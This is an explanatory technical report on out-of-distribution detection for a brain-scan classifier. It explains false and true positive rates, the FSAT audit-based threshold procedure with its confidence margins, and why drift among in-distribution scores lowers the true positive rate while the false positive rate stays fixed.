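# In-distribution shift and threshold-based detection: how the false positive rate can hold while the true positive rate falls

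## Scores, thresholds and the two error rates

Out-of-distribution detection means recognising, while a machine-learning model is in use, inputs of a kind it was not built to handle. A classifier trained to sort photographs into ten kinds of object will put a photograph of an eleventh kind into one of the ten, often with high confidence. A detector decides whether the classifier should answer. Most detectors compute a number for each input and compare it with a cut-off.

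The choice of data used to set the threshold matters once conditions change. An operator who sets the threshold using only unfamiliar examples can hold the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector accepts at a chosen level. If the familiar inputs then change, that share stays the same, but the detector rejects more inputs that the model could have handled. An operator who monitors only the share of unfamiliar inputs accepted will not notice the problem.

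### A detector for brain scans

*Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak, 2024) gives the example of a classifier trained on brain scans of healthy people and people with Alzheimer's disease. Eventually it will receive a scan from someone with a different condition, such as a tumour. The classifier can assign only two labels and both would be wrong, so the scan should go to a doctor.

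Scans of the two kinds the classifier was built for are in-distribution (ID). All others are out-of-distribution (OOD), and the fraction of incoming scans that are OOD is the OOD share, γ. For each scan x, the detector computes a score g(x), which is higher when the scan looks more ID. If the score exceeds the threshold λ, the detector accepts the scan and the classifier issues its diagnosis. If not, the scan goes to the doctor.

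The score can be almost anything that tends to separate the two groups. The oldest baseline in common use is the classifier's highest class probability, on the assumption that this probability is lower for unfamiliar inputs. Another score is the distance from the input to its nearest neighbours in the training data. Neither separates the groups perfectly, so some tumour scans will score high and some healthy scans will score low.

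That gives two rates to keep track of. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of OOD inputs that the detector wrongly accepts. The true positive rate (TPR), which statisticians also call power, is the share of ID inputs that it rightly accepts. Write F_OOD(λ) for the share of OOD inputs that score λ or less, and F_ID(λ) for the same share among ID inputs. These are the cumulative distribution functions of the two sets of scores, and since the detector accepts whatever lies above the threshold,

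FPR(λ) = 1 − F_OOD(λ)

TPR(λ) = 1 − F_ID(λ)

Each rate depends only on the scores of one class, and neither depends on the OOD share. Both rates fall as the threshold rises, so unless the score improves, an operator can let fewer strange scans through only by sending more ordinary ones to the doctor.

In one of their simulations, Vishwakarma and colleagues draw ID scores from a normal distribution with mean 5.5 and OOD scores from one with mean −5, both with standard deviation 4. They set the OOD share to 20%, so of 1,000 scans, 800 are ID and 200 are OOD. The two formulas give these results at four thresholds.

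| Threshold λ | FPR | TPR | OOD scans accepted, of 200 | ID scans sent to the doctor, of 800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.08 | 16% | 95% | 33 | 40 |
| 0.25 | 9% | 91% | 19 | 76 |
| 1.58 | 5% | 84% | 10 | 131 |
| 4.31 | 1% | 62% | 2 | 306 |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots TPR against FPR for every possible threshold. The four rows are four points on one such curve. Choosing a threshold selects a point on the curve, while a better score or a drift in either class changes the curve.

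Researchers often summarize the curve by the area under it, the AUROC. As *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks* (2018) explains, this area is the probability that a randomly chosen ID input scores higher than a randomly chosen OOD input. In the simulation the AUROC is about 97%, but a detector that accepts 95% of the ID scans still accepts one in six OOD scans. The AUROC can be high despite this error rate because it averages over every threshold, while a hospital has to run the detector at a single threshold.

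### The sign convention: in-distribution is positive

From here on, ID is the positive class, so a false positive is an out-of-distribution scan that the detector accepts. Much of the anomaly detection literature instead makes the outlier the positive class, because detectors are built to find outliers. In that literature, a false positive is a false alarm, meaning an ordinary input that the detector flags.

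The field has never settled on whether ID or OOD samples count as positive. In the widely used OpenOOD benchmark suite, *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) treated ID samples as positive, while *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) treated OOD samples as positive and reversed the score, so that a high value indicates an OOD input. Becktor, Schöller and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects*, found papers on outlier detection that cite one another but switch between the two ways of computing the false positive rate without saying so.

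The effect of the swap depends on the shape of the score distributions. With ID positive, the metric "FPR at 95% TPR" is the share of OOD inputs the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of ID inputs. With OOD positive, it is the share of ID inputs the detector rejects when it rejects 95% of OOD inputs. In the simulation above, both are about 16%, but only because the two distributions have the same spread. If the standard deviation of the ID scores doubles to 8 and nothing else changes, the metric is 75% with ID positive and 31% with OOD positive.

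The meaning of a guarantee also depends on which class is called positive. As Vishwakarma and colleagues point out, some statistical work on outlier detection guarantees control of the false positive rate with outliers as positives. In the terms used here, that guarantee sets a lower bound on the TPR but does not limit the FPR.

Medical examples can make these terms confusing. In *ASAT*, a follow-up to the 2024 paper, Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak (2025) argue that false positives are often the worse error. They illustrate this with cancer, where finding a cancer that does not exist may only lead to further tests, whereas missing a real one can be fatal. A clinician would call the non-existent cancer a false positive, but in their argument it represents the milder error, the false negative.

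### Setting the threshold for 95% TPR

Before deployment, a developer usually has plenty of ID data, because the classifier was trained on it, but little idea of what strange inputs will turn up. Developers therefore commonly set the threshold from ID data alone, by scoring held-out ID inputs and picking the value that 95% of them exceed. In the simulation this value is −1.08, shown in the first row of the table.

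The standard way to compare detectors is to fix the threshold so that a chosen percentage of ID inputs passes, then count the OOD inputs that also pass. *In or Out?* (2023) states this as a decision rule. The percentage is nearly always 95. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) defined the metric this way, with ID as the positive class, and *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) defines it in nearly the same words.

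This is a reasonable way to compare scores, since every detector then rejects the same fraction of ID inputs. But it doesn't control the FPR when a detector is in use. The threshold is set from F_ID, while the FPR depends on F_OOD, and nothing in the procedure connects the two. The FPR can therefore change whenever a new kind of OOD input arrives.

The FPR at 95% TPR has been very high. Vishwakarma and colleagues cite FPRs of 60% to 96% from the 2022 edition of OpenOOD, and Yamada and colleagues give 32% to 91% for the part of the benchmark that uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, as ID data. The OpenOOD paper reports only AUROC and leaves the FPRs to an accompanying spreadsheet, so both ranges are later researchers' readings of the results. They also describe the detectors and test sets of 2022, so they are best treated as historical.

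An FPR of 96%, at the top of the range, is no better than chance. A score that returned random numbers would accept 95% of OOD inputs at a threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs. A score need not be especially bad to give an FPR at the lower end. On the CIFAR-100 benchmark, with OOD images that resemble the ID images, Yang and colleagues report an AUROC of 80% for the highest-class-probability baseline. If the ID and OOD scores were normally distributed with equal spread, that AUROC would correspond to an FPR of roughly 67% at 95% TPR.

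### Why limit the false positive rate first

For the hospital, accepting a tumour scan is a more serious error than rejecting a healthy one. When the detector rejects a healthy scan, a doctor has to read a scan that the classifier could have handled. When it accepts a tumour scan, the classifier reports either a healthy brain or Alzheimer's, and perhaps nobody checks the scan again. It therefore makes sense to set the highest tolerable FPR, α, first and then accept as many ID scans as that limit allows.

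The limit alone would not be enough. A threshold so high that nothing passes has an FPR of zero, and it also makes the classifier pointless. Vishwakarma and colleagues therefore ask for the highest TPR among all thresholds whose FPR is at most α. Because both rates fall as the threshold rises, the answer is simply the lowest threshold that respects the limit:

λ* = the smallest λ for which FPR(λ) ≤ α

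With α at 5%, the simulation gives λ* = 1.58, the third row of the table. Compared with the 95% practice, 23 fewer strange scans in every thousand get an automatic diagnosis, and the doctor reads 91 more ordinary ones. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong diagnosis does and how busy the doctor is. A user sorting holiday photographs might well prefer the first row.

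The definition of λ* doesn't use the ID scores, so an operator can estimate λ* from OOD samples alone. A threshold at λ* fixes the FPR and lets the TPR vary, the reverse of the 95% practice, which fixes the TPR.

### Four changes that are easy to confuse

A deployed detector's behavior can change for several reasons. These may look much the same to the doctor, since each can change which scans the doctor receives.

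ID drift is a change over time in the distribution of ID scores. Suppose that more older patients begin to attend the hospital and that their scans, healthy or not, look a little less like the training data. ID scores then fall, so more ID scans land below the threshold λ*, which lowers the TPR but does not affect the FPR.

OOD drift is the corresponding change among the OOD inputs. If a disease whose scans resemble those of Alzheimer's becomes more common, the OOD scores rise. When their mean goes from −5 to −4 in the simulation, the threshold of 1.58 lets through about 8% of OOD scans instead of 5%, while the TPR stays at 84%. A limit on the FPR has to guard against this drift, which requires a new threshold.

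A change in the OOD share does not affect either rate, because each is a share within its own class, and λ* stays the same. But it does change what the staff see. If the OOD share in the simulation rises from 20% to 50% with the threshold at 1.58, the share of scans sent to the doctor grows from 32% to 56%, and the OOD share of accepted scans grows from 1.5% to nearly 6%. Anyone judging the detector by those two figures would conclude that it had got worse, although it treats every scan exactly as before.

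What counts as ID can change even when the scans do not. In the 2024 paper the ID classes are healthy brains and Alzheimer's, whereas Yamada and colleagues make healthy brains and tumours ID and give Alzheimer's as an example of OOD. The two papers differ in this way even though their teams overlap. Such a redefinition can sharply raise the FPR within a single hospital. Suppose that 200 of the 800 ID scans show Alzheimer's, that they score like the rest, and that the hospital decides to leave this diagnosis to specialists. The OOD class then grows from 200 scans to 400. At the old threshold the detector accepts 10 of the original 200 and about 167 of the Alzheimer's scans, so the FPR rises from 5% to 44% although no score has changed.

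### Covariate shift

A common cause of ID drift is covariate shift, a change in how inputs look that leaves their classes the same. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a blurry photograph of a dog. If "dog" is one of the classifier's categories, the photograph is still ID, and the classifier should label it a dog. A photograph of something outside the categories would be OOD even in perfect focus, a kind of difference usually called semantic shift. In the hospital, a new scanner with different contrast would produce covariate shift in every scan it takes.

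Covariate shift is a change in the inputs, whereas ID drift is a change in their scores. Blur, for example, might hardly change a good score. ID drift can also occur without covariate shift. If Alzheimer's scans score lower than healthy ones and become more frequent, the distribution of ID scores moves even though no scan looks different from before. A new scanner changes the tumour scans as well as the ID scans, so it may cause OOD drift along with ID drift, and then the FPR is no longer guaranteed to hold.

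This report defines ID by class, so the blurry dog is ID, but other work differs. *ImageNet-OOD (2023)* describes three ways of treating such images. One early evaluation treated them all as OOD. Later benchmarks treated them all as ID, on the grounds that a model should handle blur, not merely detect it. Work on failure detection, which aims to catch the classifier's mistakes whatever their source, treats them as ID only when the classifier gets them right. If blurry dogs are ID, their falling scores are ID drift, and each one the detector rejects lowers the TPR. If they are OOD, rejecting them is correct, and a run of them raises the OOD share and may shift the OOD scores.

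## Estimating a threshold from out-of-distribution samples alone

The threshold λ* depends only on OOD scores, but a hospital has no OOD scans when it first switches the detector on. It has to find them in the incoming stream, and it learns that a scan is OOD only when a doctor reads it. Vishwakarma and colleagues designed a procedure that collects these labels and lowers the threshold as they accumulate. Yamada and colleagues later named it FSAT, for fixed scoring function, adaptive threshold.

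### The procedure

The operator first chooses the FPR limit α, an audit probability p, a failure probability δ and a grid of candidate thresholds. In the 2024 experiments, α is 5%, and p and δ are both 20%. The threshold starts at infinity, so the detector accepts nothing. Each arriving scan then goes through the following steps.

1. The detector computes the score and compares it with the current threshold.
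2. If the score is at or below the threshold, the doctor reads the scan and labels it ID or OOD.
3. If the score is above the threshold, the detector accepts the scan. With probability p the doctor reads and labels it anyway, which is an audit.
4. The system estimates the FPR at the candidate thresholds from the OOD scans labelled so far.
5. The system adds a confidence margin, ψ, to the estimates. The new threshold is the smallest candidate at which the total is at most α. If no candidate qualifies, the threshold is infinity.

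The estimate can only fall as the threshold rises, so a binary search finds the new threshold quickly.

The procedure would fail without audits because the doctor would see only scans that scored at or below the threshold. No newly labelled OOD scan would score above it, so the FPR at the current threshold would look like zero whatever its true value, and the threshold would keep dropping. Audits are also the only way to see a change in the OOD scores above the threshold.

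The doctor's reading of a scan replaces the classifier's answer, so audits correct some errors as well as measuring them. At an FPR of 5% and an audit probability of 20%, one in five of the wrongly accepted tumour scans gets a correct reading. The other four in five, which make up 4% of all tumour scans, keep a wrong automatic diagnosis. The limit α applies to the 5% FPR, before any correction.

### Why an audited scan has weight 1/p

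With p at 20%, the doctor reads only one in five accepted scans, so an OOD scan that turns up in an audit has to stand in for five. Take one OOD scan with score s and write λ_now for the threshold when it arrives. Its weight Z is

- 1 if s ≤ λ_now, when the doctor always reads the scan;
- 1/p if s > λ_now and the doctor audits the scan;
- 0 if s > λ_now and nobody audits it.

A scan's average weight is 1 whatever its score. A scan that scores at or below λ_now always has weight 1. A scan that scores above λ_now has weight 1/p with probability p and weight 0 otherwise, which averages p × 1/p + (1 − p) × 0 = 1.

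Now choose any candidate threshold λ, and count the scan's weight only if s > λ. Since the weight averages 1 at every score, the average of this count is the probability that an OOD scan scores above λ, which is FPR(λ). The threshold λ_now has dropped out of the answer. Labels collected under many different thresholds can therefore go into a single estimate:

FPR_est(λ) = (total weight of labelled OOD scans scoring above λ) ÷ (total weight of all labelled OOD scans)

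### The estimate on ten labelled scans

Suppose that the threshold stands at 2 while the doctor labels these ten scans, with p at 20%.

| Scan | Score | Doctor's label | Reason for the label | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −9.6 | OOD | below threshold | 1 |
| 2 | −7.9 | OOD | below threshold | 1 |
| 3 | −6.2 | OOD | below threshold | 1 |
| 4 | −4.8 | OOD | below threshold | 1 |
| 5 | −3.5 | OOD | below threshold | 1 |
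| 6 | −1.1 | OOD | below threshold | 1 |
| 7 | 0.8 | ID | below threshold | 0 |
| 8 | 1.4 | OOD | below threshold | 1 |
| 9 | 3.6 | OOD | audit | 5 |
| 10 | 7.2 | ID | audit | 0 |

The weights add up to 12. At a threshold of 2, only scan 9 counts as a false positive, so the estimated FPR is 5/12, or 42%. At a threshold of 1, scan 8 also counts, and the estimate rises to 6/12, or 50%. At a threshold of 4, the estimate is zero. Without the weights, the estimate at a threshold of 2 would be 1/8, or 12.5%, which is too low because most of the OOD scans that the detector misses never reach the doctor.

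The two ID scans don't affect any of the estimates, which would be the same even if scan 7 had scored −3 and scan 10 had scored 12.

Ten scans are far too few for a reliable estimate. If these scores came from the simulation in the previous section, the true FPR at a threshold of 2 would be 4%, not the estimated 42%. If the audit had missed scan 9, the estimate would have been zero. The weights make the estimate right on average, but one scan can still change it a lot.

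### The number to divide by

The 2024 formula uses the same weights but divides by N, a count of OOD scans that the paper describes in two ways. The paper introduces the estimate with N as the number of scans the doctor has identified as OOD, but in the main theorem N is the number of all OOD scans observed so far, including accepted scans that nobody labelled.

In the example, the doctor has identified eight OOD scans, so the estimate at a threshold of 2 would be 5/8, or 63%. If four more tumour scans had passed without an audit, the full count would be 12 and the estimate would be 5/12, or 42%. If only two had passed, it would be 5/10, or 50%.

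The proof that the estimate is right on average relies on the full count of OOD scans, which no operator can know because unaudited tumour scans go unnoticed. Counting only the labelled scans makes the estimate too high. The error is small once the threshold has settled. At a true FPR of 5% and p of 20%, the doctor sees 96% of OOD scans, so the estimate is about 5.2%. The error is also on the safe side, because the detector would settle at a true FPR of about 4.8% instead of 5%.

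Yamada and colleagues avoid the problem by dividing by the sum of the weights, as in the formula above. This sum can be computed from labelled scans alone, and on average it equals the true number of OOD scans. Their estimate is a ratio of two random quantities, so it is not exactly unbiased in a small sample, but their proof does not require it to be. The proof uses a quantity that averages to zero for each incoming scan. This quantity equals Z × (1 − FPR(λ)) if the score exceeds λ and −Z × FPR(λ) otherwise.

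### The confidence margin

An estimate that is right on average is often too low, and a threshold based on it would then let too many tumour scans through. When Vishwakarma and colleagues ran the procedure with no margin at all, the FPR went over the limit. The margin that they prove in their appendix has the whole bracket under the square root:

ψ = √( (3c / N) × [ 2 log log(3cN / 2) + log(2L / δ) ] )

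c = 1 − β + β / p²

The logarithms are natural, and N is the number of OOD scans. The margin shrinks roughly as 1/√N, so four times as many OOD scans make it about half as wide.

The factor c allows for the extra noise from audits, and β is the fraction of OOD scans that entered the data through an audit. An ordinary labelled scan can change the weighted count by at most 1, but an audited one can change it by 1/p, and the noise depends on the squares of these amounts. When p is 20%, the square of 1/p is 25. At an FPR of 4%, the doctor audits 0.8% of OOD scans, so c is about 1.2. If p fell to 5%, the doctor would spend less time on audits, but c would rise to 1.8 and the margin would be nearly a quarter wider.

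L is the number of candidate thresholds in the grid. The procedure picks the smallest candidate that passes, and a candidate can pass by chance if its estimate is too low, so a margin valid for only one threshold would be too small. The term log(2L/δ) divides the permitted failure probability δ among the L candidates, so that the margin holds for all of them at once with probability at least 1 − δ.

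The log log term is needed because the system recomputes the threshold after every scan, perhaps 100,000 times, and each recomputation is another chance to be wrong. A standard confidence interval, whose width is a constant times 1/√N, covers only one sample size fixed in advance. If the system keeps updating the estimate, the estimate will eventually fall outside that interval. The law of the iterated logarithm, a classical theorem about random walks, describes how large these deviations get in the long run, and their size depends on log log N, which grows very slowly. When c is 1, the term 2 log log(3cN/2) is about 4 for 1,000 OOD scans and about 5 for 100,000.

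The samples are also not independent, because whether the doctor labels today's scan depends on today's threshold, which depends on yesterday's labels. Results for independent samples therefore do not apply. But given everything that has happened so far, the current threshold is a known number and the next OOD scan has an average weight of 1. The running total of the errors is therefore a martingale, which means that on average it drifts neither up nor down, like a gambler's winnings in a fair game. *Sharp Finite-Time Iterated-Logarithm Martingale Concentration* (Balsubramani, 2014) proves a bound for martingales that holds at all times after a starting point, and the 3 and the log log in ψ come from that theorem.

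Balsubramani's theorem does not fit FSAT exactly, because it assumes that the largest possible size of each step is a constant fixed in advance. In FSAT, the size is 1 or 1/p depending on where the score falls, and c averages the sizes that occurred. The 2024 proof applies the theorem without addressing this difference, as does the proof for ASAT. To meet the theorem's assumption exactly, an operator could assume a step of 1/p for every OOD scan. With p at 20%, that would set c to 25 and make the margin nearly five times as wide.

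### The margin used in the experiments

Vishwakarma and colleagues consider the constants in the proven margin pessimistic, and they use a different one in their experiments:

ψ_exp = 0.5 × √( (c / N) × [ log log(0.75cN) + log(1 / δ) ] )

The grid size L no longer appears, and the constants are much smaller. They chose the constants by simulation, tossing a fair coin 10,000 times, computing an interval for the chance of heads after every toss, and repeating this 100 times. They picked constants that kept the average failure rate below 5%. This is a weaker test than the theorem requires, because it covers one unknown probability instead of a whole grid, leaves out the audit weights, and measures the average failure rate over time instead of the chance of ever failing.

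The two margins differ greatly. The figures below use c = 1, δ = 20% and, for the proven margin, a grid of 1,000 thresholds.

| OOD scans | Proven margin | Margin used in the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| 354 | 33% | 4.8% |
| 1,000 | 20% | 3.0% |
| 10,000 | 6.4% | 1.0% |
| 100,000 | 2.1% | 0.3% |

With α at 5%, a detector cannot accept anything until the margin is below 5%. The proven margin falls below 5% after about 16,600 OOD scans, and the experimental one after about 330. The experimental margin kept the FPR within the limit in the simulations, which is good evidence that it works on data of that kind. But the theorem does not cover it, so a hospital that adopts it is relying on the simulations.

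Even the narrower margin lowers the TPR. After 10,000 OOD scans in the running example, the threshold would be near 2.0 instead of 1.58, and the TPR would be about 81% instead of 84%.

### What the theorem guarantees

The theorem assumes a stationary setting, in which scans are drawn independently from a fixed mixture of ID and OOD, so the two score distributions and the OOD share stay constant. It also assumes that both score distributions have sub-Gaussian tails, which makes extreme scores rare. Under these assumptions, three things hold simultaneously with probability at least 1 − δ.

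The first is safety, meaning that after a starting time t₀, the true FPR at the chosen threshold never exceeds α. The starting time is when cN reaches 173 log(8/δ), which is about 640 OOD scans when δ is 20% and c is 1. The threshold is still infinite at that point under the proven margin, so this condition makes no practical difference there. Under the experimental margin, the detector begins to accept scans before the theorem would apply.

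Next comes a bound on the time until the procedure finds a usable threshold:

T = (2C₁ / γα²) × log( (4C₂ / δ) × log(C₃ / α) ) + (1 / γ²) × log(4 / δ)

Here C₁, C₂ and C₃ are positive constants, unrelated to those in the experimental margin. The leading term is the number of OOD scans needed to shrink the margin to α, converted into a number of incoming scans using the OOD share γ. The other term allows for the chance that unusually few OOD scans arrive.

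The last part gives the time the threshold takes to become nearly optimal. Let η be a tolerance, such as two percentage points. The true FPR is within η of the limit after a time given by the same formula with η/2 in place of α, provided that the estimated FPR lies between α − η/2 and α. The threshold approaches λ* from above, so the detector starts out too strict and accepts more ID scans as the margin narrows.

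### The wait for a first usable threshold

Vishwakarma and colleagues measured these times, averaged over ten runs, in a simulation with the experimental margin and a mean OOD score of −6 instead of −5. The number of OOD scans is the first of these times multiplied by the OOD share.

| OOD share γ | Inputs before a first usable threshold | OOD scans among them | Inputs before the FPR is within 2 points of the limit |
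|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,770 | 354 | 9,004 |
| 10% | 3,549 | 355 | 26,435 |
| 5% | 7,054 | 353 | 39,864 |
| 2.5% | 14,167 | 354 | 70,559 |

The number of OOD scans is almost the same in every row and is close to the 330 or so at which the experimental margin reaches 5%. The procedure needs a fixed number of OOD scans, so it takes eight times longer when they are eight times rarer. The doctor reads every scan in the meantime. The times in the last column are much less certain. At an OOD share of 2.5%, their standard deviation is about 35,000, half the average.

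With the proven margin and the grid of 1,000 thresholds, the wait would be around 83,000 inputs if 20% of them are out-of-distribution, and more than 660,000 if 2.5% are. A hospital with few unusual patients might never see enough inputs.

The limit α affects the wait even more than the OOD share does, because α is squared in the formula. Yamada and colleagues varied the limit in a simulation of ASAT, which uses the same threshold step with a somewhat wider margin. The score was a linear function of a single number, so ASAT could stretch and shift it but could do little to improve it. At an OOD share of 20%, the wait was 209 inputs for a limit of 20%, 2,534 for 5% and 66,004 for 1%. After 100,000 inputs, the detector with the 1% limit accepted 50% of ID inputs, while the ideal threshold would have accepted 71%.

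The audit probability p did not affect the wait, since there are no audits until the detector accepts an input. It did affect the workload afterwards. Across 100,000 inputs, raising p from 5% to 40% increased the number of human labels from about 36,000 to 60,000, while the final TPR changed by less than one percentage point.

### Where in-distribution data could enter

By the time FSAT finds its first threshold, the doctor has labelled far more ID scans than OOD ones. When 2.5% of scans are OOD, the doctor has labelled about 13,800 ID scans. FSAT stores these labels, and one might expect it to use them in several places.

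The classifier and its score come from ID training data, but the score is fixed before deployment, so ID scans that arrive later do not change it.

FSAT can accept as many ID scans as possible without the TPR estimate this would normally require, because the lowest safe threshold always gives the highest TPR.

An ID scan has weight zero in both the numerator and the denominator of the FPR estimate. If the denominator were instead the number of all labelled scans, a run of low-scoring ID scans would enlarge it, which would reduce the estimated FPR and lower the threshold.

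The margin depends on N, which counts OOD scans, and on β. One sentence in the 2024 paper defines β in terms of the number of audited "points", which could include ID scans. The theorem and the glossary both specify OOD points, and the proof is valid only with that meaning, because only OOD scans contribute steps to the martingale. The operator chooses the remaining quantities, α, δ, p and the grid, in advance.

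ID scans don't affect the thresholds that a given series of labelled OOD scans produces. An operator could delete every ID scan from the record, rerun the calculation and get the same thresholds in the same order. ID scans do affect how long the process takes, since more ID scans arrive between OOD scans when the OOD share is low.

An operator could estimate the TPR from the unused labels. ASAT estimates the TPR when it learns a new score, but it uses a set of ID examples fixed before deployment, so it also leaves the doctor's new ID labels unused. *CHILD* (Ye, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for medical images that does use such labels. The method raises the score of a new image that resembles ones a doctor has confirmed as ID, but it offers no guarantee on the FPR.

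## Why the false positive rate stays put while the true positive rate falls

Neither λ* nor FSAT's estimates of it depend on the ID scores, so ID drift can lower the TPR without affecting the FPR. Anyone who knows the score distributions can calculate the drop in TPR exactly.

### The best threshold is a quantile

Since FPR(λ) = 1 − F_OOD(λ), the condition FPR(λ) ≤ α in the definition of λ* is the same as F_OOD(λ) ≥ 1 − α. Therefore

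λ* = the smallest λ for which F_OOD(λ) ≥ 1 − α

This is the definition of the (1 − α) quantile of the OOD scores. When α is 5%, 95% of OOD scans score at or below this quantile.

Now let the ID scores drift, so that a new distribution function G_ID replaces F_ID while F_OOD stays the same. The definition of λ* does not contain F_ID, so λ* is the same number as before. The FPR at λ* is 1 − F_OOD(λ*), which does not contain F_ID either. Only the TPR changes:

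TPR before the drift = 1 − F_ID(λ*)

TPR after the drift = 1 − G_ID(λ*)

The true positive rate falls by G_ID(λ*) − F_ID(λ*), the increase in the share of ID scans that score at or below the threshold. A healthy scan whose score falls from 2 to 1 adds to this loss because it crosses the threshold of 1.58, while one whose score falls from 12 to 3 stays above the threshold and doesn't.

Vishwakarma and colleagues state this result when they describe the problem and again when they discuss changing distributions. It holds whether the change is gradual or sudden, because the argument applies separately at each moment. Their theorem assumes that both distributions are fixed, but the part of the proof that limits the FPR uses only OOD scans, so that limit still holds under ID drift. The old OOD labels also remain valid, so the operator has no reason to discard them.

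The proof doesn't require the scores to have a smooth distribution. The FPR at λ* is exactly α if the distribution is smooth, but it can be lower if many OOD scans share the same score. Suppose the score is the classifier's highest class probability, and 8% of OOD scans get a value that the computer rounds to 1. Any threshold below 1 then lets through at least 8% of OOD scans, so with a 5% limit λ* is 1. The detector accepts nothing, and the TPR is zero before and after any ID drift. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)*, discussed below, handles such jumps with a generalized inverse of the distribution function.

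### What happens when ID data sets the threshold

If the threshold stays fixed, ID drift does not change the FPR, regardless of which data the operator used to choose the threshold. The choice of data matters when the operator re-estimates the threshold.

Operators commonly set the threshold to give a 95% TPR. In the simulation, that threshold is −1.08 and the FPR is 16%. If the ID mean falls from 5.5 to 5 and the operator keeps the old threshold, the TPR falls to 94% and the FPR stays at 16%. If the operator then uses fresh ID scans to restore the 95% TPR, the threshold drops to −1.58 and the FPR rises to 20%. With an ID mean of 3, restoring the TPR would raise the FPR to 36%.

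The same drift produces different errors under the two rules. An operator who restores the TPR accepts more OOD scans, while one who limits the FPR sends more ID scans to the doctor. The drift has made ID scans harder to tell apart from OOD scans, and changing the threshold can't undo that.

### The formula for normally distributed scores

Let the OOD scores have mean μ_OOD and standard deviation σ_OOD, and let the ID scores have mean μ_ID and standard deviation σ_ID. Write Φ for the standard normal distribution function and z for its (1 − α) quantile, which is 1.645 when α is 5%. If both sets of scores are normal,

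λ* = μ_OOD + σ_OOD × z

TPR(λ*) = Φ( (μ_ID − μ_OOD − σ_OOD × z) / σ_ID )

The numerator is the distance from the threshold to the ID mean, and dividing by σ_ID expresses that distance in ID standard deviations. The first line contains no ID quantity.

The formula is another form of a standard model of the ROC curve. *Comparison of Semiparametric, Parametric, and Nonparametric ROC Analysis for Continuous Diagnostic Tests* gives the curve for any two distributions as ROC(t) = 1 − F₁(F₀⁻¹(1 − t)), where t is the FPR and F₀ and F₁ are the cumulative distribution functions of the negative and positive classes. The threshold is F₀⁻¹(1 − t), which depends only on the negative class, so ID drift changes the TPR through F₁ and leaves the threshold for a given FPR unchanged.

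When the two standard deviations are equal, the whole curve depends only on d′, the distance between the two means in standard deviations. *Lognormal Lorenz and normal receiver operating characteristic curves as mirror images* derives TPR = Φ(Φ⁻¹(FPR) + d′). In the simulation, d′ is 10.5/4, or 2.625. At an FPR of 5%, Φ⁻¹(FPR) is −1.645, so the TPR is Φ(0.980), or 83.6%.

### The simulated drift

The simulation used so far comes from an appendix to the 2024 paper, where Vishwakarma and colleagues used it to test ID drift. They lowered the mean ID score from 5.5 to 5 at input 50,000, left everything else unchanged, and ran the simulation ten times with different random seeds.

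They show the results as curves, without giving the final rates. They report that the TPR at 5% FPR fell and that the methods otherwise behaved as they had without drift. The formula gives the values the curves should approach, calculated from the stated distributions rather than measured in the runs.

| | Before the drift | After the drift |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal threshold λ* | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| FPR | 5.0% | 5.0% |
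| TPR | 83.6% | 80.4% |
| ID scans sent to the doctor, of 800 | 131 | 157 |

The runs themselves should fall slightly short of these TPRs, because the confidence margin keeps the estimated threshold above λ*.

The drift doesn't create a new threshold for the method to find, since λ* is 1.58 both before and after input 50,000. Vishwakarma and colleagues could seem to suggest otherwise when they write, before describing the result, that they expect their method to "gradually adapt to the threshold achieving the new TPR". The estimated threshold may keep moving after the drift as the margin narrows, but it would have moved the same way without the drift.

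The small drift in this simulation, an eighth of a standard deviation, lowers the TPR by 3.3 percentage points. The size of the drop depends on how many ID scans score near the threshold. With a 10% FPR limit, the threshold would be 0.13, further from the bulk of the ID scores, and the same drift would lower the TPR by 2.2 points. With a 1% limit, the threshold would be 4.31 and the drop would be 4.8 points. In this example, the hospital with the strictest limit starts with the lowest TPR and loses the most.

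### Larger drifts

The same calculation works for any ID mean. The table keeps the OOD distribution, the standard deviations and the OOD share as they were.

| Mean ID score | TPR | ID scans sent to the doctor, of 800 | FPR | OOD scans accepted, of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 | 84% | 131 | 5% | 10 |
| 5 | 80% | 157 | 5% | 10 |
| 3 | 64% | 289 | 5% | 10 |
| 0 | 35% | 523 | 5% | 10 |
| −5 | 5% | 760 | 5% | 10 |

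The TPR falls fastest when the ID mean is close to the threshold, because ID scores are densest around their mean. A one-unit drop in the mean lowers the TPR by about 6 points when the mean is near 5.5 and by about 10 points when it is near 1.58.

In the last row, the ID and OOD scores have the same distribution, so the detector accepts 5% of each group and does no better than accepting scans at random. The doctor reads 950 of every thousand scans, not counting audits, yet the FPR is exactly at its limit.

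Such a threshold would still be nearly optimal under the 2024 theorem, which measures optimality by the gap between α and the true FPR, regardless of the TPR. This makes sense for a fixed score, since no safe threshold could accept more ID scans. But a threshold can be optimal for its score and still have a very low TPR.

### Drifts that raise the TPR

ID drift can also raise the TPR. If the hospital starts to see patients who resemble the training data more closely, and the mean ID score rises to 7, the TPR goes up to 91% while the FPR stays at 5%. FSAT would not lower its threshold in response, because a lower threshold would break the FPR limit.

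The TPR depends on the spread of the ID scores as well as their mean. If the mean stays at 5.5 but the standard deviation shrinks from 4 to 3, fewer scores fall below the threshold and the TPR rises to 90%. If the standard deviation instead doubles to 8, the TPR falls to 69%.

The two effects can work against each other. If the ID mean rises to 6.5 while the standard deviation doubles, the average ID scan looks more familiar than before, but the TPR falls to 73% because many more scans have very low scores. An operator who tracked only the average ID score would think the detector had improved.

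### A drift in one group of patients

All these examples move the ID scores together, but in a hospital, a change may affect only some patients. Suppose a tenth of the ID scans come from patients over 80, and a change in this group lowers its mean score to −1 while the standard deviation stays at 4. The other ID scans keep their mean of 5.5.

The threshold is still 1.58. The detector accepts 84% of the other patients' ID scans but only 26% of those from patients over 80. The average TPR is

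0.9 × 83.6% + 0.1 × 26.0% = 77.9%

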